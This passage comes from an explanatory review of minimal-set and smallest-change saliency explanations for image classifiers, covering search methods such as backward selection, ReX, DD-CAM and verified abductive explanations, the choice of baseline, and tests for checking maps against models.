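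The search also differs in comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before assigning a class. It looks for a region whose embedding resembles that of the whole photograph, and whose removal leaves a photograph with an embedding that no longer resembles the original. The outlined region therefore preserves the network's general description of the image, which may include more than the evidence for one class.

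On 100 ImageNet photographs, Karimzadeh and colleagues measured how much of each map fell inside the object that people had marked. For DINO, a network trained without labels, the share was 81% for the outlines and 76% for the smooth masks of 2019. For a conventionally trained network, the smooth masks did slightly better, at 81% against 78%. This measure favors methods that can draw only one compact patch, and agreement with people's labels does not show that a map is faithful. On a direct measure of faithfulness for DINO, Karimzadeh and colleagues report 0.045 for the outlines in the main text but −0.033 in the appendix. The appendix's confidence interval includes zero, so the claimed advantage has little support.

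The search involved fewer numbers than the search for smooth masks but took longer, averaging 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1. Grad-CAM++, a popular method that needs only one backward pass through the network, averaged 0.02 seconds.

### Removing one feature at a time

Other methods keep every mask value at 0 or 1 and search directly through sets of features. Some define a minimal set as the one with the fewest features that has the required effect on the model's output, such as income alone for the refused loan. Others define it as an irreducible set, such as the loans and the missed payment together, which may be larger but contains no smaller set with that effect.

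A weaker condition than irreducibility is that no single feature can be removed without changing the answer. Computer scientists call a set that meets this condition 1-minimal. Suppose that two patches of a photograph look like grass when both are visible, but either one alone looks like part of a cat. Removing just one would change the answer "dog", but removing both would not, so a set that contains both patches can be 1-minimal without being irreducible.

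Backward selection, which Brandon Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019 to find what they called sufficient input subsets, works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline and a target score, and start with every feature visible.
2. Hide each visible feature in turn, record the score without it, and restore it.
3. Permanently hide the feature whose absence left the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features are visible, keeping a list of the order.
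5. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, and stop as soon as the score reaches the target.

For the refused loan, suppose the target margin is just above zero. The search might remove the missed payment first, since it ties with the loans, then the loans, and finally the income. Restoring the income alone gives a margin of 2, which is above the target, so the search stops with the income as the smallest sufficient set.

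The result is always 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single feature from it would bring the score below the target. Removing the feature restored last would do so. Step 3 chose that feature because removing it left the highest score, so removing any other feature in the set instead would leave the score at least as low. But the result may not be the smallest possible set, because the search never reverses an early decision. A feature removed early because it seemed dispensable while everything else was visible may belong to a smaller set, which the search can then no longer find.

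With p features, the procedure needs p evaluations in the first round, p − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. That is 6 for the loan, 307,720 for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels and about 1.26 billion for a photograph of 224 by 224. At a thousand evaluations a second, the photograph would take two weeks. Carter and colleagues later used gradients to choose pixels and removed them in batches. This makes photographs feasible but no longer guarantees 1-minimality.

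### Ranking pixels by responsibility

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that avoids most of this computation by starting with large parts of the image. ReX needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It ranks parts of the image by their responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a part has a responsibility of 1 if it is enough for the classification by itself, and 1/5 if the smallest sufficient group that includes it has five parts. In the loan example, income has a responsibility of 1, and the loans and the missed payment have 1/2 each.

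ReX randomly divides the image into four rectangles and tests their combinations, with everything else at the baseline. It assigns responsibility to the rectangles in combinations that preserve the answer, then divides each of those rectangles into four. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one intact while it divides the other. It stops when the parts contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.

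A single division can give a crude result, for example when its lines cut through the important object. ReX therefore repeats the process with 20 random divisions and averages the results into a ranking of all the pixels. Starting from a fully masked image, it then reveals pixels in that order until the model gives its original answer. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the ranking had peaks on both sides of the person, with the highest around the rear tyre.

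The number of model evaluations grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas for backward selection it grows with the square of that number. Chockler and colleagues measured a running time of about six seconds per image, including the final step. The sets averaged 3 to 4% of the image for two convolutional networks, which build their answer from small neighbouring areas. They averaged 14 to 22% for a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the image. The paper's overall figure of 3 to 5% does not cover the transformer.

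A set from ReX always preserves the model's answer with the chosen baseline, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. ReX adds pixels in order of rank and never checks whether later ones have made earlier ones unnecessary, so the set may not even be 1-minimal. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, call the set approximately minimal, because computing an exactly minimal one is intractable. They also note that the model's confidence in the answer can be very low. ReX requires only that the original class comes first, whereas backward selection lets the analyst require a particular score.

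ReX can also look for what *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a complete explanation, a minimal set that preserves the answer when kept alone and changes it when removed. In the loan example, income alone is not a complete explanation, because the loan is still refused without it. Income and loans together are, because keeping only them gives a margin of 8 and removing them gives −2. Complete explanations are generally larger than sufficient sets, but they show the effects of both keeping and deleting the same features.

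### Delta debugging

Software engineers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to know which part is responsible. Delta debugging finds that part by removing large chunks of the input, keeping any removal after which the program still crashes, and trying smaller chunks when no large one can be removed. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to image classifiers, keeping a removal if the model's prediction stays the same.

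In an example with eight units, only units 2 and 4 are necessary. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the prediction, but removing units 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8 together. Removing either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so the search tries single units and discards unit 1. It starts again with 2, 3 and 4, discards unit 3, and stops when neither 2 nor 4 can be removed. When few units are necessary, the search removes large groups early, and the number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of units. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the number of units.

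DD-CAM runs this search on units inside the network instead of on pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern appears. In a vision transformer, they are the internal representations of the image patches just before the final block. The method removes a unit by setting it to zero. Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a more natural baseline for a unit than any replacement colour is for a pixel, because it represents an absence of activation. Each test reruns only the end of the network, and the method averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds per image.

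The full procedure returns a 1-minimal set of units. For networks whose final stage adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once. They say that it gives the same guarantee, but this can fail. Suppose that three units contribute +1, +2 and −2.5 to a margin of 0.5. Removing either of the first two would make the margin negative, so the shortcut keeps both. It then removes the third, which raises the margin to 3. Either one of the remaining units could now be removed, but the shortcut doesn't test them again. The guarantee is certain to hold only if no unit counts against the predicted class.

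DD-CAM also selects units rather than regions of the photograph. To draw a map, it weights each selected unit by how much the class score drops without that unit, adds the weighted units and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. Each unit may draw on a large part of the photograph, so the highlighted pixels alone are not guaranteed to preserve the prediction.

### Explanations that come with a proof

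All these methods test sufficiency only against chosen replacement values. Abductive explanations meet the stricter standard from the first section, because the features they keep guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Contrastive explanations are minimal sets of features whose change can flip the prediction.

The refused loan has two contrastive explanations. The bank would accept if the income were high enough, or if the loans and the missed payment both disappeared. The refusal also has two abductive explanations, income with loans and income with the missed payment, because either pair guarantees a refusal whatever the remaining feature's value. A set that guarantees the refusal must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise changing the features in the omitted explanation could lead to acceptance. The abductive explanations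 are the irreducible sets that meet this condition. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the irreducible sets that contain at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

Allowing every possible value often makes these explanations large, since some extreme value of almost any feature may change the answer. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considers only inputs within a set distance of the original. Suppose that no feature of the loan form may change by more than 10, with income in thousands of pounds. The income can then rise only to £40,000, which is not enough by itself to reverse the refusal. Keeping the loans and the missed payment unchanged therefore guarantees a refusal, although it did not when the income could take any value.

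This restriction lets existing tools for checking robustness handle the problem. These tools decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. Huang and Marques-Silva start with every feature fixed and free them one at a time. After freeing each feature, they use such a tool to check whether any permitted change to the free features would alter the prediction. If none would, the feature stays free. Otherwise, they fix it again. For the loan, the income can stay free, but freeing either of the other features as well would allow an acceptance, so the explanation is the loans and the missed payment.

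One pass through the features is enough, which was not true of DD-CAM's shortcut. Fixing more features can only rule out more inputs, so a feature that had to stay fixed will still be needed after others are freed. For the same reason, if no single feature can be freed, no group of them can be either, so the result is irreducible. Checking the features in a different order may still lead to a smaller set. The smallest set overall is the smallest one that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and there may be far too many contrastive explanations to list.

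### What limits the proofs

The search needs only one question per feature, but a single question can be extremely hard to answer. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. A robustness tool first calculates rough limits on the network's outputs. If these limits don't answer the question, the tool splits the problem according to the state of one ReLU and tries again on each half. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with n.

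Tools therefore need a time limit. If time runs out, Huang and Marques-Silva assume that an adversarial example might exist and keep the feature fixed. The final set still guarantees the prediction, but it may not be irreducible. They tested the method on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier proof-based methods had handled networks with a few tens of ReLUs. The collision-avoidance networks have only five input features, so each explanation needed five questions, with a time limit of 80 minutes per question.

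Images have many more features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that provably irreducible explanations had been possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. The paper tests the standard approach on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of one minute per question. For handwritten digits, this took about four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The tool found no adversarial examples. It kept all of those pixels because time ran out, so the result did not show which of them mattered.

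Their remedy is to divide the pixels into three groups: those that the tool proves can vary together without changing the prediction, those for which it finds an altered input that does change it, and those that remain undecided. Later checks also let the undecided pixels vary, which gives the tool more ways to change the prediction. On the same digits, the explanations covered 457 pixels on average, of which 207 had a confirmed change of prediction, and the time fell to 74 minutes per image. A confirmed pixel may change the prediction only in combination with undecided ones.

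De Palma and colleagues also speed up the search by testing groups of pixels together and reusing work from earlier questions. When they look for an altered input, they start from the closest attempt so far and vary only the newly freed pixel. On networks with 20 and 100 ReLUs, these changes made the standard explanations up to 16 times faster to compute. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead uses abstraction and refinement, in which a smaller network replaces the original and grows only when it is too coarse to give an answer.

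These proofs still cover a narrow range of cases. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained was specially trained to resist small changes, and its images were digits and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantee for the digits holds only if no pixel's brightness changes by more than a quarter of the full range. With larger changes, a pixel classed as irrelevant may still affect the answer.

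## What does a single minimal answer leave out?

Most of the searches described so far return one set of features and stop. The refused loan had two deletion sets and two sufficient sets, so a search that returned one set of either kind would have missed another equally valid one. Two tiny models show how much a single answer can leave out.

### An ear and a tail

Two models each check a photograph for two features, an ear and a tail. The first answers "cat" if it detects either feature, and the second only if it detects both. The photograph contains an ear and a tail, so both models answer "cat".

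| | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion sets | ear and tail together | ear alone; tail alone |
| Sufficient sets | ear alone; tail alone | ear and tail together |

The first model gives the same answer when only the ear is hidden, because the tail is still visible. Its answer changes only when both are hidden. The second model gives that answer only when both are visible, so hiding either one changes it.

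A search for one sufficient set for the first model will highlight the ear or the tail, but never both. Which it highlights may depend only on which the program tested first. A search for one deletion set for the second model has the same problem. In both cases, the omitted feature matters exactly as much as the highlighted one.

A map that highlights only the ear would also be correct for a third model, which does not use tails. Even a viewer who knows which kind of search produced the map can rule out only one of the three models. If the ear is a sufficient set, the viewer still cannot tell whether a tail alone would also be enough, and if it is a deletion set, they cannot tell whether the model also requires a tail.

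A second answer is easy to overlook even when the whole model fits on a page. Ignatiev and colleagues use a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for anything long and "read" for anything short that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "read" only if the author is known. Given a short text by a known author in a new thread, they name "short" and "new thread" as the only minimal set that guarantees "read". But "short" and "known author" also guarantee it, because the tree predicts "read" for a known author's short text whether or not the thread is new. The slip does not affect the paper's proofs.

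### Why deletion sets and sufficient sets overlap

In general, every deletion set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. For the refused loan, both deletion sets include income, which is a sufficient set by itself. One deletion set also includes the loans and the other includes the missed payment, and these two features together form the other sufficient set.

A deletion set and a sufficient set must share at least one feature. If they shared none, hiding the whole deletion set would have to change the answer, but the answer would also have to stay the same because the sufficient set would still be fully visible.

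The rule lets us use known sets to learn about sets that nobody has computed. If hiding a single patch of a photograph changes the answer, that patch belongs to every sufficient set. If a photograph has three non-overlapping sufficient sets, every deletion set contains at least three features, one from each.

However, the argument relies on the assumption that a sufficient set, which preserves the answer when everything else is hidden, still does so when other features are visible. When only the deletion set is hidden, some of the visible features may count against the answer. Suppose a model adds 1 point for feature a, adds 3 for b, subtracts 2 for c, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. With all three visible, the total is 2. Feature a alone gives 1, so it is a sufficient set. Hiding b leaves −1, so b is a deletion set, and the two sets have no features in common.

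The rule does hold for monotonic classifiers, for which revealing more of the input never undoes the answer. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove this in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, but they also show that image classifiers are not monotonic. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled both a photograph and a small set of its pixels "ladybug". Revealing a few more pixels (10 in one part of the paper, 20 in another) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

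Some methods assume monotonicity anyway. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of 3D point clouds, uses this assumption to conclude that its 1-minimal sets contain no smaller sufficient set.

A stricter definition of sufficiency makes the assumption unnecessary. Kelly and Chockler also consider sets that preserve the answer whichever other pixels are visible. Such a set must overlap with every deletion set, because it preserves the answer even when the other visible pixels contain evidence against that answer. Abductive explanations, which are stricter still, also overlap with every deletion set.

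### How many sufficient sets a photograph has

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple sufficient sets in all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and looked for combinations that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's original confidence. Testing every combination was impossible, so they used beam search. The widest search started with 15 promising patches, added one patch at a time to each combination, and kept only the 15 best combinations after each step. For about 80% of the photographs, a set of 10 patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image, was enough.

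The paper reports an average of about two sets of patches per photograph if the sets may not overlap, and about five if two sets may share one patch. But two of its tables conflict. One gives two as the most common number of non-overlapping sets, while the other lists only one for 79% of the photographs. The experiment therefore shows that some photographs have several sets, but not how common such photographs are.

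*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) gives clearer counts. Its tool, MultEX, starts from ReX's pixel ranking. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random point on the photograph and sets everything outside the circle to the baseline. The circle grows, then moves towards higher-ranked areas, until the classifier gives the visible part the original label. MultEX then discards pixels that are unnecessary for that label, repeats the search from other starting points and selects sets of pixels that do not overlap.

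The table gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs for which MultEX found at least two non-overlapping sets. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Model | Original label comes first | Label comes first with at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
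| ViT | 31% | 5% |

Whether a photograph has several explanations therefore depends on the model and on how much of its output the explanation must preserve. ConvNeXt can recognise almost every photograph from any of several small regions, but it rarely does so with nearly full confidence. Chockler and colleagues conclude that the model needs few pixels to choose a label but many to be confident in it.

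These shares are lower limits, because a search can miss sets. Chockler and colleagues ran the beam search on the same photographs, with ResNet50 and the 90% requirement, and found two or more sets for only 30% of the photographs, compared with 48% using MultEX.

The number of sufficient sets can be enormous if they may overlap. Chockler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. In an image of four green pixels, any two form a sufficient set, so there are six sets. With 49 green patches and a threshold of 24, there would be about 63 trillion.

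A second set can also reveal a fault that the first does not. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient sets. Two included part of the racket and gave confidences of about 0.23. The third showed part of the player's shorts and gave a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two might conclude that the network had recognised only the racket.

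In other cases, the alternatives are all reasonable. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) reports three to six sets per photograph in its examples. For photographs that a network labelled "Egyptian cat", the sets included left and right eyes and ears.

Real networks can combine the behaviour of both toy models. Several patches may be needed together, while another group would do equally well. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied this in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, using 13 networks, 5,000 photographs and the 90% requirement. They allowed sets to overlap and found averages of 7 to 13 sets per photograph. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence. The average count was 297 for ResNet50 and 7,268 for the transformer Swin-T.

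ResNet50 tends to lose confidence quickly once a sufficient set is missing patches, while Swin-T loses it more gradually. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between networks to normalisation, the way a network rescales its internal values, rather than to the choice between convolutions and transformers. Two networks can have equally small sufficient sets but respond very differently to losing one more patch.

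Listing every set for every photograph would overwhelm most readers. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, translate the patches into named parts, such as a bird's head, wing and beak. They then look for a short list of part combinations that covers as many photographs of a class as possible. The result shows which combinations recur across the class, but no longer identifies exactly which pixels were enough in any one photograph.

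### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Another response is to report sets that pass more than one test. Kelly and Chockler call a deletion set a necessary explanation, because removing it changes the label. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. They also introduce the 1-complete explanation, a complete explanation that gives the same confidence as the whole photograph. Adjustment pixels are the extra pixels that bring the confidence to that level.

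One example is a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. The sufficient explanation was tiny and kept the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The complete explanation raised the confidence to 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking that explanation changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.60 then required adjustment pixels that lowered the confidence, although ResNet50 labelled those pixels "washbasin" when given them alone. The resulting 1-complete explanation covered 82% of the photograph.

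The label a network gives after masking shows what it can still recognise in the rest of the image, which a sufficient explanation cannot show. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the complete explanation, a region around the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. That region helped the network tell one kind of monkey from another, but the rest of the photograph was enough for it to recognise a monkey.

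On average across three networks and three collections of photographs, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image and 1-complete explanations covered about 53%. When Kelly and Chockler replaced the ReX ranking with one from LIME, sufficient explanations grew to about 14%, while 1-complete explanations barely changed, at 54%. The size of a sufficient explanation therefore depends heavily on the search that found it.

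The algorithm keeps adding pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places, so it passes over smaller sets that come very close to that confidence. It also adds pixels in a fixed order, so a smaller exact match may exist. For both reasons, the larger figure does not mean that half of a photograph is important.

In both models, the complete explanation contains both the ear and the tail. It no longer leaves out a feature that matters, but it also no longer shows whether the model needs both features or only one of them. A complete explanation is also not always unique. For the refused loan, income with loans is one complete explanation and income with the missed payment is another, and each leaves out a feature that counts as much as one it includes. Kelly and Chockler prove that any two complete explanations of a monotonic classifier share at least one feature, which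 here is income.

### What counts as absent

All these sets depend on what replaces a hidden feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline has to be a value that real inputs can also take. With a black baseline, the model cannot distinguish a missing pixel from a black one.

If a search hides pixels by setting them to zero, which is black, a black cat in front of a white wall looks the same whether its pixels are kept or removed. None of those pixels can belong to a deletion set or a sufficient set. The search can change only the wall, so any map it produces will highlight the wall. With a white cat in front of a black wall, the same baseline removes the cat and leaves the wall as it was, so whether zero erases the evidence depends on the photograph.

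*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) describes the same bias in attribution methods that compare an input with a black image. These methods highlight white pixels and neglect black ones, even when the black pixels make up the object. Using an average colour instead of black moves the problem to different pixels. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that an average colour may not remove the information in pixels that were already close to it.

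Zero can be just as misleading in tabular data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories. Setting it to zero assigns the input to the first category instead of removing the feature.

In the extreme case, the model gives a blank image the same label as the photograph. The sufficient set is then empty, as Kelly and Chockler acknowledge, because no part of the photograph needs to be visible for the model to give that label. This result shows something about how the model responds to blank images, but not which parts of the photograph support its label.

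Masked images also tend to look unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how this can make a model misclassify an input that still contains the relevant features. Sufficient sets would then be too large, because they must outweigh the effect of the strange surroundings, and deletion sets would be too small, because the strange appearance of the masked area helps change the label.

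Shitole and colleagues found that sufficient sets of a given size explained more photographs when they blurred the rest of the image instead of blacking it out. They suspect that black patches create artificial edges that lower the network's confidence. That would fit the first of these errors, but blur also leaves traces of the hidden object, which could itself make the sets smaller.

No baseline is obviously neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists eleven simple ways to remove information from an image, including random colours, averages, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a comparison that found a zero baseline unreliable and concluded that the baseline must suit the task. If the question is what would change for one applicant or patient, a typical case is easier to interpret than zero, but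 the answer is then relative to that case.

How an image is revealed also matters. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares an image with a version in which one factor, such as the background, is different. It gradually reveals both images and records how much the model's scores differ at each stage. In a study of 72 models, changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. The part of the response that agreed with the final difference barely changed, while the response on pairs that hardly differed once fully visible more than quadrupled. DECAF measures the size of a response and doesn't search for minimal sets. But a search that uses partial masks also relies on the model's response to partly hidden images, so it may be affected in the same way.

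Methods that let features vary within limits avoid choosing a baseline, but the limits also affect the explanation, as they did for the refused loan. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a model with two features, both equal to 1, where changing only the limits changes which features guarantee the answer. If each feature may change by at most 0.5, the answer can change only if both features do, so fixing either one guarantees it, as in the first ear-and-tail model. If each may change by up to 1, changing either one is enough to alter the answer, so guaranteeing it requires fixing both, as in the second.

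### Similar inputs, different maps

Even with a fixed baseline, norm and search, two nearly identical inputs with the same output can receive different maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, including many based on gradients. According to the survey, it is well documented that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while hardly affecting the prediction. The survey excludes counterfactual explanations, so these results may not apply to smallest-change maps.

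Some of the instability must carry over, because the smallest L2 change lies along the gradient when the boundary is close enough. If slightly altering the input moves it into a region with a different gradient, and the nearest boundary is also in that region, the map changes too.

Depending on the shape of the boundary, two almost identical inputs can also have very different maps. Suppose the second toy model measures how strongly it detects each feature, and its score is the lower of the two values. It outputs "cat" as long as this score is above zero. One photograph has an ear value of 1.00 and a tail value of 1.01, and another has 1.01 and 1.00, so both score 1.00. The smallest L2 change that brings the score to zero lowers only the ear value in the first photograph and only the tail value in the second, so their maps have no feature in common.

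The size of the smallest change cannot jump in this way, even when the location of the nearest boundary point, and so the map, does. The two photographs are about 0.014 apart in L2 distance. One path from the second photograph to the boundary goes to the first and then follows the first's shortest path. The second's distance to the boundary is therefore at most about 0.014 greater than the first's, and the same argument works in reverse.

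Sufficient sets can change abruptly for a similar reason. If the ear alone preserves 91% of the original confidence and the tail alone preserves 89%, a search with a 90% threshold accepts only the ear. A slight change in brightness could swap the two figures, and the map would then show the tail instead. Such changes are possible, but finding out how often they occur would require testing minimal searches on pairs of similar photographs.

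These explanations avoid at least one known weakness of other attribution methods. Adding the same constant to every pixel and adjusting the network's first layer to cancel it leaves the predictions unchanged, but some methods then produce a different map. Kelly and Chockler prove that their explanations stay the same if the baseline shifts by the same constant. A minimal perturbation also stays the same, because it is the difference between two inputs that have shifted equally. But if the analyst leaves the baseline at zero, zero now represents a different colour, and the sufficient and deletion sets may change.

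## How can a map be checked against the model?

Researchers can rarely compare a saliency map with a known correct one, because nobody can tell directly by inspecting a neural network which pixels its answer depended on. They rely on indirect tests, each of which assumes something about how a correct map should behave.

### Removing and revealing features

The most common tests remove or restore features in the order the map ranks them. For the deletion score, the analyst removes features one at a time, most important first, and records the model's score for the original class at each step. For the insertion score, the analyst starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve of the model's scores. A good ranking makes the model's score fall quickly in deletion, giving a small area, and rise quickly in insertion, giving a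 large one.

Suppose a map of the refused loan ranks income first, then the loans, then the missed payment. Deleting the features in that order lowers the margin for refusal from 14 to 4, then to −2, then to −8. Inserting them in the same order raises it from −8 to 2, then to 8, then to 14. The reverse ranking gives 8, 2 and −8 in deletion and −2, 4 and 14 in insertion. It does worse on both tests because the margin falls more slowly in deletion and rises more slowly in insertion.

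A good deletion score is evidence that removing the top-ranked features weakens the answer, and a good insertion score is evidence that revealing them restores much of it. Both findings apply only to the chosen baseline. *Back to the Baseline* proves that even for a linear model, deletion favours the gradient multiplied by the input when the baseline is zero, and the plain gradient when it is random noise. The paper also found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training data, while most of the deletion score came from more natural ones.

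Two related tests examine one selected set of features instead of a whole ranking. Sufficiency measures how far the model's probability drops when only the set remains, and comprehensiveness measures how far it drops when the set is removed. For the model that answers "cat" if it detects either an ear or a tail, a map that marks only the ear gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because the ear preserves the answer, and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because the tail preserves it too. A third standard measure, infidelity, applies many random changes to the input and compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

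Removal tests also give misleading results for signed attributions. In the loan example, the gradient for income is −1 because each extra £1,000 lowers the margin for refusal by one point. That is the lowest of the three gradients, so a signed ranking puts income last. But removing income means setting it to the baseline, which is £10,000 above what the applicant earns, and this causes the largest drop in the margin. The test therefore counts the ranking as wrong, although the gradient described the model correctly.

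Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found that a standard removal test ranked the gradient only slightly above random scores even for linear models, where the gradient describes the model's local behaviour exactly. Their replacement, which they tried on 4,744 explanations of credit records and skin photographs, accounts for the sign of the attribution and the direction in which the feature moved. It measures much the same property as infidelity, but uses no random sampling and was typically about ten times faster. It suits maps that keep their signs, such as FIMAP's, but cannot assess a map that squares the changes, as Elliott and colleagues' does.

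### Comparing the map with the object

Localisation tests compare the map with an outline or box people have drawn around the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the outline or box. Other versions measure how much of the map lies inside it. These tests take little computation and need no baseline.

Localisation tests such as the pointing game assume that the model relies only on the object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that neural networks also use the surroundings. In the tennis photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket", part of the player's shorts was enough to produce the label. A map of the shorts would count as a miss, although it correctly identifies a sufficient set. If a network recognised boats entirely by the water around them, every faithful map would fail the pointing game, and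 someone who had never seen the network could pass by circling the boat. A good localisation score therefore shows that the map agrees with people, but it is evidence about the model only if other evidence shows that the model uses the object.

The grid pointing game avoids hand-drawn boxes. The analyst joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, asks for a map of one class, and measures how much of the map's positive values fall on the matching photograph. An evenly spread map scores 25%. But the network processes the whole grid, so one photograph can affect the network's score for another photograph's class. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, two breeds of dog sat in opposite corners, and features of the second dog affected the score for the first, so a map that marked both dogs could be correct.

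The DiFull test changes the network so that only one photograph in a grid of four can affect the score being explained. The network processes each photograph separately and gives each one its own final classification stage, so any importance assigned to the other three is certainly wrong. The grid also repeats one class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that mark whatever looks like the class. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a network's internal feature maps, marked both copies. Gradient maps scored close to chance on the grid pointing game but nearly perfectly on DiFull, because a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero.

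DiFull can expose definite errors, but it cannot show whether a map is right within the correct photograph. It would also reveal little about an exact smallest-change method, which passes automatically because altering a photograph that has no influence would make the change larger without bringing the input closer to the boundary.

### Randomising the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues popularised another check in 2018. The analyst replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned, and may only trace edges in the photograph.

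Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, applied this check to SEAMS, their method for finding a small region that preserves a model's output. Across 100 photographs, the maps for the trained and randomised networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by only 4%. Repeated runs on the same trained network gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so chance variation in the search does not explain the difference.

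The check can disqualify a method, but passing it proves little. A map with its ranking reversed, so that the least important pixels came first, would change just as much when the weights changed. SEAMS maps for two different trained networks also had a correlation of only about 0.3, so a low correlation does not show that one of the maps is wrong. Smallest-change methods should usually pass, because a randomised network has a different decision boundary.

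### Robustness-S

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, wanted a test that did not involve removing anything. They used the smallest adversarial change, but allowed it to alter only some of the features. For an input x, a classifier f and a set of features S, they define Robustness-S as

min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ is zero outside S

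Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size, which their experiments measure with the L2 norm. The analyst calculates this value twice, once for the features that the map marks as important and once for all the others. Two assumptions connect the values to the quality of the map:

- If the important features stay fixed, changes to the others have less influence on the answer. The value for the other features should therefore be high.
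- If only the important features may change, even a small change can alter the answer. The value for the important features should therefore be low.

The earlier model has the score 4a + 3b + 0c and changes its answer at zero. For an input that scores 5, the smallest change that reaches zero is 1.25 if only a may change, 1.67 if only b may change, and 1 if both may. Changing c alone never changes the answer. A map that ranks a as the most important feature therefore does better by both criteria than one that ranks b first.

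Like the smallest-change maps, the test gives the same result for this input and the one with a = 1.25 and b = 0. Robustness-S can therefore support the claim that an answer is sensitive to certain features, but not that those features produced the score.

Finding the exact smallest change to an input is intractable for a large network, so Hsieh and colleagues used an attack, projected gradient descent. It repeatedly follows the gradient and then undoes any change to the features that must stay fixed. It can miss smaller changes, so its results are upper limits on the size of the smallest change. They tested sets of 5% to 45% of the features and reported the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 100 examples. The table gives their results for handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

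| Map | Digits: only important pixels change (lower is better) | Digits: only the others change (higher is better) | Photographs: only important pixels change | Photographs: only the others change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Wachter's counterfactual | 102.8 | 69.9 | 46.1 | 27.1 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 176.6 | 78.6 | 158.0 | 21.6 |
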